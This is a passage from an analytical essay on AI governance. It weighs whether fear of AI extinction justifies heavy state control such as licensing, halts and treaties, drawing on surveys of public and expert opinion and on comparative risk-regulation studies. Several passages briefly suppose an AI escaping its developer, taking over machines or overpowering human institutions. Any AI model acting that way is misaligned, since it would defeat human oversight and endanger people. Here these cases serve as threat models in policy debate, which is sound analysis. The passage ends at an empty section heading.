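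The blogger thedavidsj, a former adviser to the US government on chip export controls, thinks a permanent authoritarian society could be worse than no future, because it could contain vast suffering. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, he applies this concern to controlling computing power, the method treaty advocates favour most. Inspectors can track uranium to a power station without monitoring how people use the electricity, but chips are general-purpose, so he thinks strictly controlling them would mean intruding on everyone who uses them. He spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses and concluded that there probably isn't one.

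He still supports some export controls and rules that make chip sellers identify their customers. His objection is stronger against a treaty that covers small computers and ordinary software than against one that covers only the largest training centres, which few people use directly.

### How control could backfire

Ben, the imaginary person who expects control to raise the risk from 10% to 11%, denies the premise that control works. The forum post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes one way he could be right. In that scenario, American rules drive AI research abroad, and within one to four years the world is back where it started, except that the research is more spread out and takes place in the countries that care least about safety. Nearly all the safety work Americans did in the meantime is useless, because they could learn little about the dangerous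 systems from the weaker ones they studied.

The effect of halting on extinction risk depends on how careless the rival is and how likely it is to halt too. Carlsmith gives an example in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your own country builds superintelligence, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your country halts and the rival takes over, the risk rises by 10 percentage points. If the rival has a better than 20% chance of halting too, your halt lowers the risk on average. If the rival's project carried a 90% risk, that chance would have to be above 50%.

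Those figures leave out who would hold power if everyone survives. Carlsmith thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that a halt could let authoritarian states catch up with democracies and gain lasting dominance.

Treaties can also backfire by spreading knowledge. Within one country, a company can show its secrets to a neutral regulator without revealing them to competitors. But an international body would probably employ people from rival countries. If it had to judge whether an American project was safe enough to continue, the United States would expect the project's secrets to reach China, where a hidden programme could use them. The treaty could avoid this by never approving any project, but that would also prevent safety research that requires studying advanced systems.

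During a halt, a hidden programme could catch up with the leaders using less computing power. Carlsmith calculates that, at about the rate of algorithmic progress described earlier, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up a little over two years after the leader stopped, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. A halt might slow algorithmic progress by reducing the number of experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up. He concludes that a treaty could probably hold for a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer, but that algorithmic progress could cause a halt lasting decades to fail.

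Carlsmith nevertheless thinks opponents of a slowdown often avoid the hardest case, where humanity survives only by slowing down. Some of them accept that this case is realistic. If they still oppose any serious slowdown, he says, their position for that case amounts to "our plan is to die". This is a good reply to people who dismiss restraint because it looks politically unlikely. It works less well against Ben, who can answer that a badly designed halt would also lead to extinction in that case.

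Carlsmith takes seriously the danger that heavy control could backfire, but he doesn't reject it altogether. He thinks it quite reasonable to make it illegal for a company to proceed until an independent body certifies that its system meets clear safety standards, which amounts to licensing. His main doubts are about rivalry between countries, so they count much more against a global halt than against a national licence that lets a country keep some of its lead.

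### Waiting for a warning sign

Some people agree that strict control may eventually be necessary but want to introduce it only once AI reaches a stated capability. For now, they reject the premise that nothing milder would do as well. Dean Ball, who criticised the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, has moved in this direction. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ball opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025 because the new "reasoning models" impressed him. SB 53 is a transparency law, so even his later position falls well short of heavy control.

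Waiting avoids the harm of strict rules if the danger never appears, but regulators might miss the warning sign. To compare these effects, suppose strict control would cause 50 million deaths by delaying medicines, the warning sign appears in half of possible futures, and all the extinction risk lies in that half. Regulators notice the sign in time in 80% of those futures. In the other 20%, they impose control too late to save anyone, and it still causes the full 50 million deaths.

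| Person | Strict control now | Strict control after the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (control cuts risk from 10% to 3%) | 510 million lives saved | 423 million lives saved |
| Carla (control cuts risk from 1% to 0.5%) | 10 million lives lost | 7 million lives saved |

Carla should wait, and Ana should act now unless regulators have about a 96% chance of noticing the sign in time. So conditional rules suit people who think the danger is moderate or the warning reliable. People who think the danger is high have reason to accept some unnecessary strictness, but they may also want conditional rules as a fallback if no government will act now.

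Carlsmith favours a version he calls "building the brakes", in which governments prepare the means to stop AI development and then decide, at each new level of capability, whether to use them. He also thinks the rules should give developers a realistic way to get permission to continue. He describes an argument by Bostrom that counts only the interests of people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen their lives, some of them would die before benefiting with every year of delay. Bostrom concludes that a halt of at most a few years would generally be good for them, even if the risk at the start is 99%, because the benefit of waiting depends on how quickly the risk falls.

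Carlsmith roughly estimates that 0.75% of people die each year, and that other threats have perhaps a 0.1% yearly chance of ending or permanently crippling civilisation. On these figures, another year's halt to AI development is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points for people who care mostly about future generations, and by up to 1 point for others. He thinks research could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 99% can therefore still reject an indefinite moratorium, if they expect safety research to stop making progress while other dangers continue.

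People also have to be able to agree that the warning sign has appeared. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI was already doing much of the work of building the next AI. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reported early tests in which the best agents could not yet carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents produced. Both claims can be true, because AI has advanced fastest on tasks whose results people can easily check, and much of engineering consists of such tasks. But if a law took effect when AI could "automate AI research", the two sides might disagree about whether it was already in force.

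Companies have reasons to abandon a conditional promise just when keeping it starts to hurt them. The forum post *Anthropic has solved alignment* says Anthropic had a policy of pausing if its safeguards fell behind, and hoped competitors would make similar commitments. They didn't, so Anthropic dropped the strict pause and kept the reporting. A law would remove this particular excuse because it would bind competitors too. Governments would have to pass the law before the sign appeared and assign someone other than the developers to look for it.

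### Resilience instead of restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the extinction scenario. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent and predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They admitted that they couldn't be certain, so much of their policy argument is about what governments should do while experts disagree. Someone who takes extinction seriously can't dismiss that argument just because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the scenario.

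*AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures meant for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. It favors resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation, which means restricting who can have powerful AI. According to a summary of the paper, nonproliferation creates single points of failure and concentrates power. If all the protection depends on keeping AI away from bad actors, one leak or one cheaper way to train a model could defeat it.

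Narayanan and Kapoor developed the point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

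They expect such measures to escalate. Other developers can match the best models within months, so a government serious about keeping those abilities from spreading would have to license new releases and restrict models that anyone can download. It would then face demands to do the same for the next powerful technology.

Their historical evidence comes mostly from computing. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors that would let it read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Another example is tools that automatically search software for flaws, which have long been far better at this than people and which anyone can download. Defenders gained more from these tools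 than attackers did, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems.

For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend helping hospitals, schools and power companies find their weaknesses, and improving the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help against terrorists whether or not they used AI. But most of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples involve human attackers and harms that left plenty of people alive to repair the damage. Humanity can't recover from extinction, so resilience can protect against it only by stopping an attack before it succeeds. Better-defended computers might prevent an escaped AI from taking over millions of machines, but it is much less clear whether they would stop a superintelligence, and past software flaws are poor evidence about that.

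The argument from uncertainty also depends on probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to give. They are right that strict control could do great harm if AI is normal, but leaving AI uncontrolled could kill everyone if it isn't. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI isn't normal has to weigh the risk of extinction in that case against the harm of strict control in the other 90%. The later essay concedes that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. It warns mostly against making nonproliferation the main defence, which a government could avoid by both licensing frontier models and making its hospitals' computers more secure.

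Resilience is also politically difficult, because it requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local organisations to act on what they learn. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this, and think it helps explain why officials are tempted to impose an order on a few AI companies instead. They want governments to get better at ordinary policymaking. Someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years may doubt that governments will improve in time, and that doubt could push them towards licensing.

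Their November 2026 essay with Bommasani, which announces a new research organisation, puts more weight on rapid progress. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to measure it for early warnings. They still think that people and organisations will limit how fast AI changes society. They see making AI systems safe as one of several defences, and resilience as the most neglected of them. They write that slowing AI down can provide valuable time, but criticise people who treat slower progress as the main way to keep society safe.

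This leaves Kapoor and colleagues much closer to Amodei or Carlsmith than the phrase "normal technology" suggests. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether an AI system could become powerful enough to overpower human institutions. Kapoor and colleagues call the belief that it could "technological determinism" and don't share it. If they did, they would have much less reason to expect resilience to be enough.

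### Existing law and self-regulation

Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wrote on X in September 2026 that prosecutors and regulators could already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or defective products. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) pairs her post with one by Trump, who promised to look for bad conduct using the existing criminal and civil justice system. Lind concludes that existing laws, with some modifications, are adequate for any threats from AI. He also rejects regulating AI as a single technology, because its uses in medicine, commerce and national security differ so much.

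Of these three, only Lind clearly argues that the danger is exaggerated and that existing law should therefore be used instead of a new system, as his headline suggests. Trump has called the fear a hoax, though he promises in the post to watch for misconduct. Khan doesn't take a position on extinction in the passage Lind quotes. She objects to letting discussions of new laws distract from enforcement, but adds that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws". That is compatible with a licensing law, so she agrees with Lind less than he implies.

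A believer in extinction risk could still use the argument to deny that heavy state control would achieve more than good enforcement of existing laws. Those laws are ready to use, and a chief executive who fears prison for releasing an untested system has a strong reason to test it. But prosecution, like liability, mostly comes too late, and the system that causes extinction might never have been on sale. Lind's sector-by-sector approach has a similar gap. Medical regulators can check an AI doctor, but no sector regulator would obviously be responsible for a general model that escapes from its developer during training.

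Aram Gavoor of George Washington University defends self-regulation through "soft law", meaning norms that an industry broadly agrees to and the state doesn't directly enforce. In Lind's account, Gavoor thinks soft law can deal adequately with dangerous abuses of AI. Because that view concerns misuse, it doesn't show whether he accepts the risk of extinction. Lind replies that most of Gavoor's successful examples come from industries that could do the public relatively little harm. The exceptions are a body that polices American stockbrokers and one that works on road safety.

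Self-regulation appeals to people who distrust governments, and engineers at the companies know more about their systems than officials do. But it deals poorly with the problem Patel described, in which a careful company pays for safety measures that its rivals skip. Anthropic's abandoned pause is a small example. Soft law might work better if a few companies controlled all frontier AI development and could watch each other closely. They would probably need antitrust permission, though, and critics of Amodei's proposals already suspect them of wanting it for commercial reasons.

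### Strict rules without fear of extinction

Other people want strong public action on AI, but not mainly because of extinction risk. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, responded to that year's one-sentence statement on the day it was released. They accepted that progress in AI had perhaps made a rogue system more likely to wipe out humanity, but they weren't convinced that preventing this was a global priority. They were more worried about people using AI to accumulate power and wealth, and suspected that the rules industry leaders proposed would strengthen those leaders' own position.

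They still wanted governments to apply the precautionary principle and build institutions that could reduce present harms and handle new ones. They also asked whether there was "anywhere, a democratic majority for creating such systems at all". If there isn't, a government could forbid superintelligence on democratic grounds alone, without estimating the probability of extinction.

Lazar and colleagues used the direct inference against the statement's signatories. They wrote that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything to national governments. They guessed that most signatories thought the danger was further off. Their inference has the gap discussed earlier, since neither step would necessarily lower the risk. Hubinger's later estimate makes their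 challenge harder for his employer to avoid, but it doesn't supply the missing premises.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, goes further in discounting the technology. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) treat artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of what people can, as a mythology that helps companies avoid scrutiny. They want public action because AI lets a few firms control infrastructure, weakens workers and is used to violate people's rights, for example in immigration enforcement. Their claim in June 2025 that AI failed at even basic tasks in many real settings now looks dated, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because they oppose the concentration of power whether or not the technology works well.

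Brennan and colleagues praise the US Justice Department for seeking to break up Google's advertising technology business and make the company sell its Chrome browser. A break-up is a drastic use of state power, but it is not heavy control as defined here, because the new owners could build any model they liked. It might even worry someone who fears extinction, since splitting a large AI developer into competing firms could speed up the AI race. A licensing system that left three companies in charge of frontier AI might reassure Hubinger but would alarm Brennan and colleagues.

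## Whether people who see more danger want more regulation

Some people fear extinction but oppose heavy state control, and others want strict rules without fearing extinction, but we can't tell from a handful of published writers how common either view is. The proportionality claim is about policy, but it would be more plausible if individuals wanted stricter rules when they saw more danger, because elected governments respond at least partly to voters. Psychologists began studying this link in the 1970s with hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides, and researchers have more recently asked similar questions about AI.

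### Dread

The psychologist Paul Slovic made the best-known case for a link between fear and the wish for regulation in *Perception of risk* (1987). The paper built on an earlier study, described in *Rating the Risks*, in which he and his colleagues asked three groups of lay people and one group of experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item with a score of 200 was judged 20 times as risky.

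They also rated each item on nine characteristics. For dread, they judged whether people had learned to live with the risk and could think about it reasonably calmly, or dreaded it at the level of a gut reaction. Other characteristics included whether people took the risk voluntarily, whether they could control it, and how likely an accident was to be fatal.

Lay people's judgments of risk closely followed their ratings of dread and deadliness. The experts' judgments followed annual deaths and had no relation to dread, deadliness or any of the other seven characteristics rated. Nuclear power divided the two groups most clearly, partly because lay people were thinking about disasters. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous for nuclear power, while an official safety study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 immediate deaths.

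Slovic's 1987 article covered ratings of 81 hazards on 18 characteristics. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so he used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many related ratings with a few underlying scores. One score, "dread risk", combined the feeling of dread with lack of control, potential for catastrophe, deadliness, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The higher a hazard's dread-risk score, the more people wanted strict regulation to reduce its risk.

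Extinction by AI would presumably score near the top on all of these. But Slovic compared hazards, and the proportionality claim for individuals requires comparing people. If everyone wanted strict rules for nuclear power and light ones for bicycles, dread and desired regulation would match perfectly across hazards, but we still wouldn't know whether the people most afraid of nuclear power wanted stricter rules for it than people who were less afraid.

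### How closely worry and support go together

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, made that comparison for AI using a May to July 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, chosen to match the national population. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a series of statements. Four of these measured perceived risk: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, that it may harm the respondent, that it may harm people in the United States, and that it may harm future generations.

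Three more statements measured support for slowing AI down through public campaigns or government regulation, and the last three measured support for bans on smarter-than-human AI, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. The first two bans would be heavy state control, and the data centre ban was explicitly global, so the survey comes close to testing whether worried people support that kind of control.

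People who saw more danger mostly did want more regulation. The correlation between perceived risk and support for bans was 0.64, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, about 72% of people who saw above-average risk would also support bans more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation between perceived risk and support for a slowdown was 0.60.

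Bullock and colleagues then estimated the effect of perceived risk while holding trust, age, income, politics and other characteristics constant. They expressed the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in support for a slowdown | Change in support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
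| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |

On the original scale, people who perceived 1.6 points more risk tended to support bans about one point more, which is a strong relationship for a survey of political attitudes. But all the measured characteristics together explained only 46% of the variation in support, so many people must not have fit the pattern.

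The result has several weaknesses as evidence about extinction. Only one of the four risk statements mentioned extinction, and the average answer to it was 3.9, slightly below the neutral point of 4. Average support for bans was 4.7. Many respondents therefore seem to have supported a ban without thinking extinction likely, perhaps because they feared other harms. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. Because agreement always meant concern about risks or support for bans, this tendency may have made the relationship look stronger than it was.

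A larger and more recent study found a much weaker link. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to society, and whether it requires regulation. The correlation was 0.11, so about 54% of people with above-average worry would also have above-average support for regulation.

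Part of the difference comes from the questions. Someone who thinks AI "requires regulation" may want only labels on fake videos, and the average answer was already 5.3 out of 7, so worried people had little room to go higher. A correlation also understates the relationship because it measures a straight-line trend, and support for regulation did not rise steadily with concern. With other characteristics held constant, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, but people in the middle scored 0.21 points lower than the optimists. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and also the most supportive of regulation, which would weaken the correlation across all seven countries.

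The most natural way to reconcile the two studies is to suppose that perceived danger has more influence on how strict people want the rules to be than on whether they want any. This is a guess, because the surveys differed in year and country as well as in their questions.

### Whom people want in charge

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment. Each respondent compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. Because these features were random, any difference in how often people chose a proposal must have come from the features or from chance.

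People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. Having governments write the rules and making the rules international each added only about 3 points. People who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety, but their views on who should write the rules and at what level differed less from other people's. Worry seems to affect what people want regulation to achieve more than who they want to control it. The direct inference from danger to heavy state regulation requires an effect on both, because heavy state control moves decisions from companies to the state.

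The results are also discouraging for a treaty between the United States and China. International rules were popular in the other five countries, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules by 4 points. But Lundgren and Tallberg didn't ask about extinction or offer a choice between a licence and a ban. Someone might want national rules for AI in the workplace and a treaty on superintelligence.

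In the American survey, people who said they trusted governments were less likely to support bans, with a correlation of −0.20. This is probably because trusting people tend to trust everyone involved, and someone who trusts the companies sees less need to stop them. Trust in government went with more support for slowdowns and bans only when Bullock and colleagues compared people who had similar levels of trust in companies and AI.

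The main measure of trust in government also combined two different attitudes. One question asked how far people trusted governments, and two asked whether governments had the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used the trust question alone, the effect of trust on support for bans fell from 0.12 to 0.08. The average answer was 3.1 out of 7 for trust in governments, but 4.8 for their power to enforce rules on AI development. Many Americans seem to have thought that governments could control AI, but not to have trusted them much to do it.

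Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear relation between trust in either governments or technology firms and general support for regulation. But people who trusted their government more had a stronger preference for rules written by governments rather than companies. That preference was weaker among people who trusted technology firms, though they still slightly preferred government rules.

### Experts, voters and officials

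People who know more about AI might connect danger and policy differently. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters in October 2023. They asked how likely 18 harms, including human extinction, were in the next decade or two. They then asked whether people should accelerate AI progress, maintain its pace, slow it down or pause it indefinitely.

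Voters thought the existential risks more likely than experts did, and they were also more inclined to slow AI down. That fits the proportionality claim, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported the link only between the two groups, so their results don't show whether the experts who feared extinction were the ones who wanted a slowdown. The groups also differ in ways unrelated to perceived risk, since a pause could end an AI researcher's career. Gruetzemacher's team has published the anonymised answers, so others can look for the link within each group.

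Over half of each group wanted international treaties and organisations to manage the risks, rather than companies or national governments. This may not mean they supported a treaty, because the option also included non-governmental organisations and would have appealed to anyone who distrusted both companies and national governments.

The samples also limit what the comparison can show. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and only 1.5% took part, so the experts could easily have been unusually worried or relaxed. The voter sample needed so much statistical adjustment to match the electorate that it was about as informative as a random sample of 140 people.

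In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research to reduce the risks deserved higher priority. These results suggest that fairly high estimates of the danger are common among researchers, without any consensus on slowing down. But the figures are totals for the whole group, so the researchers who wanted faster progress could be the ones who saw little risk.

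Among American local officials, support for AI regulation varies with party as well as perceived danger. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 of them in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. The share expecting AI's overall impact by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. The joint rise fits the proportionality claim, although the publicity around ChatGPT could have affected each view separately.

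In 2023, 84% of Democratic officials and 68% of Republican officials supported regulation, even though the two parties expected broadly similar harms from AI. So two officials with the same fears can disagree about regulation because they already disagree about the role of government.

The seven-country public survey found no clear difference in support for regulation between left and right. In the American survey, conservatives supported bans slightly more than liberals, but no longer did so once Bullock and colleagues accounted for perceived risk and trust. Conservatives may be more comfortable banning a technology than creating an agency to supervise it, but neither study tests that explanation.

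### When the remedy affects belief in the danger

So far, perceived danger has been treated as a cause of support for regulation. Causation could also run the other way, with people who dislike regulation playing down dangers that seem to call for it. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this idea in four studies. They use the term to mean the habit of doubting a problem because its proposed solution is politically unwelcome.

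In their best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some read about a solution based on government regulation, such as a carbon tax, while others read about a free-market one, such as green technology. Everyone then said how much they thought temperatures would rise.

Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) reports that 55% of Republicans who read about the free-market solution expected a temperature rise at least as large as the one in the statement, compared with only 22% of those who read about regulation. Both groups saw the same climate evidence, so the proposed solution appears to have made the difference. Democrats' beliefs did not depend on which solution they read about.

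Another of Campbell and Kay's studies found a similar response among liberals. Supporters of gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed solution was to make guns easier to get. Campbell explained that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

Some of this scepticism might be reasonable. A reader who sees a scientific claim beside a carbon tax may trust the claim less, suspecting that someone chose it to promote the tax. That suspicion would be even more natural with AI, because companies that warn of extinction have also asked for an exemption from antitrust law. Campbell and Kay also said that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

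None of the AI surveys described above tests for solution aversion. Researchers could test for it by giving everyone the same evidence about losing control of AI, then telling half of them that experts recommend a global ban and the other half that experts recommend private insurance and voluntary testing. If solution aversion applies, people who distrust government should give a lower probability of extinction when they are told about the ban.

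There is some reason to doubt that the effect was strong for AI in the early 2020s. Republican and Democratic officials had similar expectations of harm. If Republicans had been denying the danger to avoid regulation, they would probably have expected fewer harms. Perhaps few people had yet connected the danger of AI with a particular remedy. That could change now that proposals for bans and treaties are better known.

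If solution aversion applies to AI, people who insist that extinction risk requires heavy state control could make some listeners less likely to believe in the risk. If the climate experiment's results held for AI, 550 out of 1,000 listeners who dislike regulation would accept the danger when the speaker proposed a market solution, but only 220 would when the speaker proposed a ban. Opponents of regulation could exploit this by telling the same listeners that anyone who takes the danger seriously must want a world government.

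A campaigner who thinks only a ban would work still has a difficult choice. The additional 330 people might accept the danger but support nothing stronger than insurance, which the campaigner thinks is useless. Hiding the proposed ban would also be dishonest. The campaigner would do better to present the evidence for the danger separately from the argument for the ban, and to say openly that someone can accept the evidence and reject the argument.

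Solution aversion also makes the American survey harder to interpret. The correlation of 0.64 could arise because fear leads people to support bans, because dislike of bans leads people to dismiss the danger, or because something else, such as distrust of technology companies, causes both. A survey that asks both questions only once can't separate these explanations. The seven-country experiment can't either, because Lundgren and Tallberg randomly assigned the features of the proposals but not how risky people thought AI was.

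### What people infer and what they ought to infer

Even if fear does lead people to support bans, they might be reasoning well or badly. Someone who wants a ban only because AI is frightening has committed the politician's syllogism. If they also believe that governments could enforce a ban, they have supplied one of the missing premises. Many of the Americans in the 2023 survey may have reasoned this way, since on average they thought governments had the power to enforce rules on AI.

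The benefit a person expects from a ban is their estimate of the risk without one, multiplied by the proportion of that risk they think the ban would remove. Suppose one person expects a ban to halve the risk and another expects it to remove a twentieth. If both raise their estimate of the risk without a ban from 2% to 10%, the expected benefit rises from 1 to 5 percentage points for the first person, but only from 0.1 to 0.5 points for the second. The first should become much keener on a ban, while the second has little reason to change their mind. Researchers could find out which expectation is more common.

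Perceived danger should have a much greater effect on support for regulation among people who think control would work. If it has the same effect on people who think control would fail, they are probably responding to the danger alone. The main analysis by Bullock and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities, because it adds the effects of perceived risk and trust in government instead of testing whether one depends on the other. A better survey would ask people how likely they think extinction is with and without a specific measure.

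People who reason well in this sense could still be wrong about r. Most have had no reason to study how inspectors would find hidden chips or what a secret project could achieve, so their confidence that a ban would work is weak evidence that it would.

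## Whether governments act in proportion to danger

Even if frightened voters want stricter rules, governments may not adopt them. Researchers on risk regulation have compared how states treat hazards as different as dog bites, smoking and nuclear power. If governments acted in proportion to danger, they would be strictest about the hazards they thought most dangerous, and two countries facing the same hazard would regulate it similarly unless one was more worried about it.

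### What a year of life costs

A government that wanted to save as many lives as possible on a limited budget would buy the cheapest protection first and stop at about the same cost per life saved in every field. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) gathered published economic analyses of 587 American measures against premature death, including vaccinations, airline safety rules and limits on arsenic. They calculated each measure's cost per year of life saved.

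Some measures saved more money than they cost. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 in medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. The most expensive measure, a limit on chloroform from paper mills, cost $99 billion per year of life saved. In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tammy Tengs and John Graham calculated that moving the same money to more cost-effective measures would save 60,200 more American lives every year.

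These figures became popular with people who think governments respond to danger haphazardly. But the law professor Heinzerling (2002) pointed out in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that the list mixed real policies with ideas that no government had carried out. Nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls that no agency had adopted, and nobody had formally proposed the chloroform limit. Of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study, the Environmental Protection Agency had implemented only 11. Tengs told the Senate that the study had treated just 20 of its 185 measures as wholly unimplemented, so by Heinzerling's count its calculations reallocated money from at least 59 measures that had no spending.

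This badly weakens the 60,200 figure. It even slightly supports the proportionality claim, because agencies often rejected these measures for costing more than they were worth. What remains is the more modest finding that the options available to American officials varied enormously in cost, and those for toxins were usually the worst value.

A high cost per year of life saved also doesn't show that policy ignores perceived danger. Many people dread chemicals that cause cancer, so officials who spent heavily on controlling toxins may have been following public fear rather than death statistics. Researchers can use these costs to check whether policy follows measured harm, but nobody has measured any deaths from extinction by AI.

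### The same hazards in Europe and America

Researchers who compare countries can easily choose the hazards that suit their theory. To avoid this, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, drew 100 risks at random from 2,878 distinct risks, which they had compiled from nearly 12,000 entries in 403 published lists. For every year from 1970 to 2004, they judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each risk more strictly, scoring 1 for Europe, −1 for the United States and 0 for a tie or a case they couldn't decide.

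The average score was −0.02, or 0.04 when the team gave more weight to the judgments it was surest of. Neither differs significantly from zero. But differences in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so Europe and the United States could still have treated individual risks differently. The two tied in every year for 33 risks, but for 12 of those the team had found no information about any rules. Without those 12, the two tied throughout for only 21 of 88 risks, about a quarter. For the rest, one side was stricter for at least part of the period.

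Hammitt and colleagues didn't measure how dangerous each risk was, so a hazard that killed thousands counted as much as one that killed nobody. They also compared laws as written, without checking enforcement. Their study therefore can't show whether strictness rises with danger. But it suggests that danger alone doesn't determine the rules, since two rich societies with access to the same science often adopted different rules.

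A defender of the proportionality claim could reply that Europeans and Americans perceived the dangers differently, and sometimes they probably did. Europe became more cautious about genetically modified food, while the United States became more cautious about fine particles in the air and the risk of mad cow disease from blood. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) attributes the mixed pattern to particular crises, public responses to them, and the people and institutions that handled each risk.

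The political scientist David Vogel sees a much clearer pattern. According to The Regulatory Review, he argues that American rules were generally stricter than European ones until about 1990, and that European rules have generally been stricter since. He attributes the change to shifts in public opinion, political leaders' preferences and the criteria for judging policies. Wiener and colleagues reply that he chose prominent cases, and that only 5% of their random sample showed a full reversal. Both accounts treat public alarm as a factor in regulation, but not as sufficient by itself.

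Governments are also inconsistent within a single country. In *The Government of Risk*, Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin (2001) compared nine British "regimes", meaning the rules, institutions and habits that deal with a particular risk. They looked separately at how much regulation there was, how the state organised it and how regulators behaved (described in Regulatory Frontlines, *Brief book review*, 2019). A regime can have extensive rules but regulators who are reluctant to enforce them, so there may be no single answer to whether a country is "strict" about a risk.

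*Explaining risk regulation regimes* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999) also covers two of their cases, radon in the home and dangerous dogs outside it. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and causes around 1,100 lung cancer deaths a year in Britain. The government mostly offers householders advice and leaves them to pay for repairs, although employers must by law protect workers from it. Dogs killed only a few people a year when Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act in 1991, within three months of a much-publicised attack on a six-year-old girl. The Act banned the breeding and sale of pit bull terriers.

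Some of this disproportion makes sense. A householder who learns about radon can fix the house, but a child in the park can't do much about a stranger's dog. A government that stepped in only where people couldn't protect themselves would be stricter about dogs than about radon, even if dogs killed fewer people. By that reasoning, it should be stricter still about an AI system that could kill people who had never used it.

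Hood and colleagues tested three explanations for the differences: that the state acts where markets and courts fail to protect people, that it does what the public wants, and that it serves organised interests. No single explanation fits all nine regimes. The third is especially relevant to AI, because a few wealthy companies would bear most of the cost of strict rules while everyone alive would share the benefit.

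### The tragedy of the uncommons

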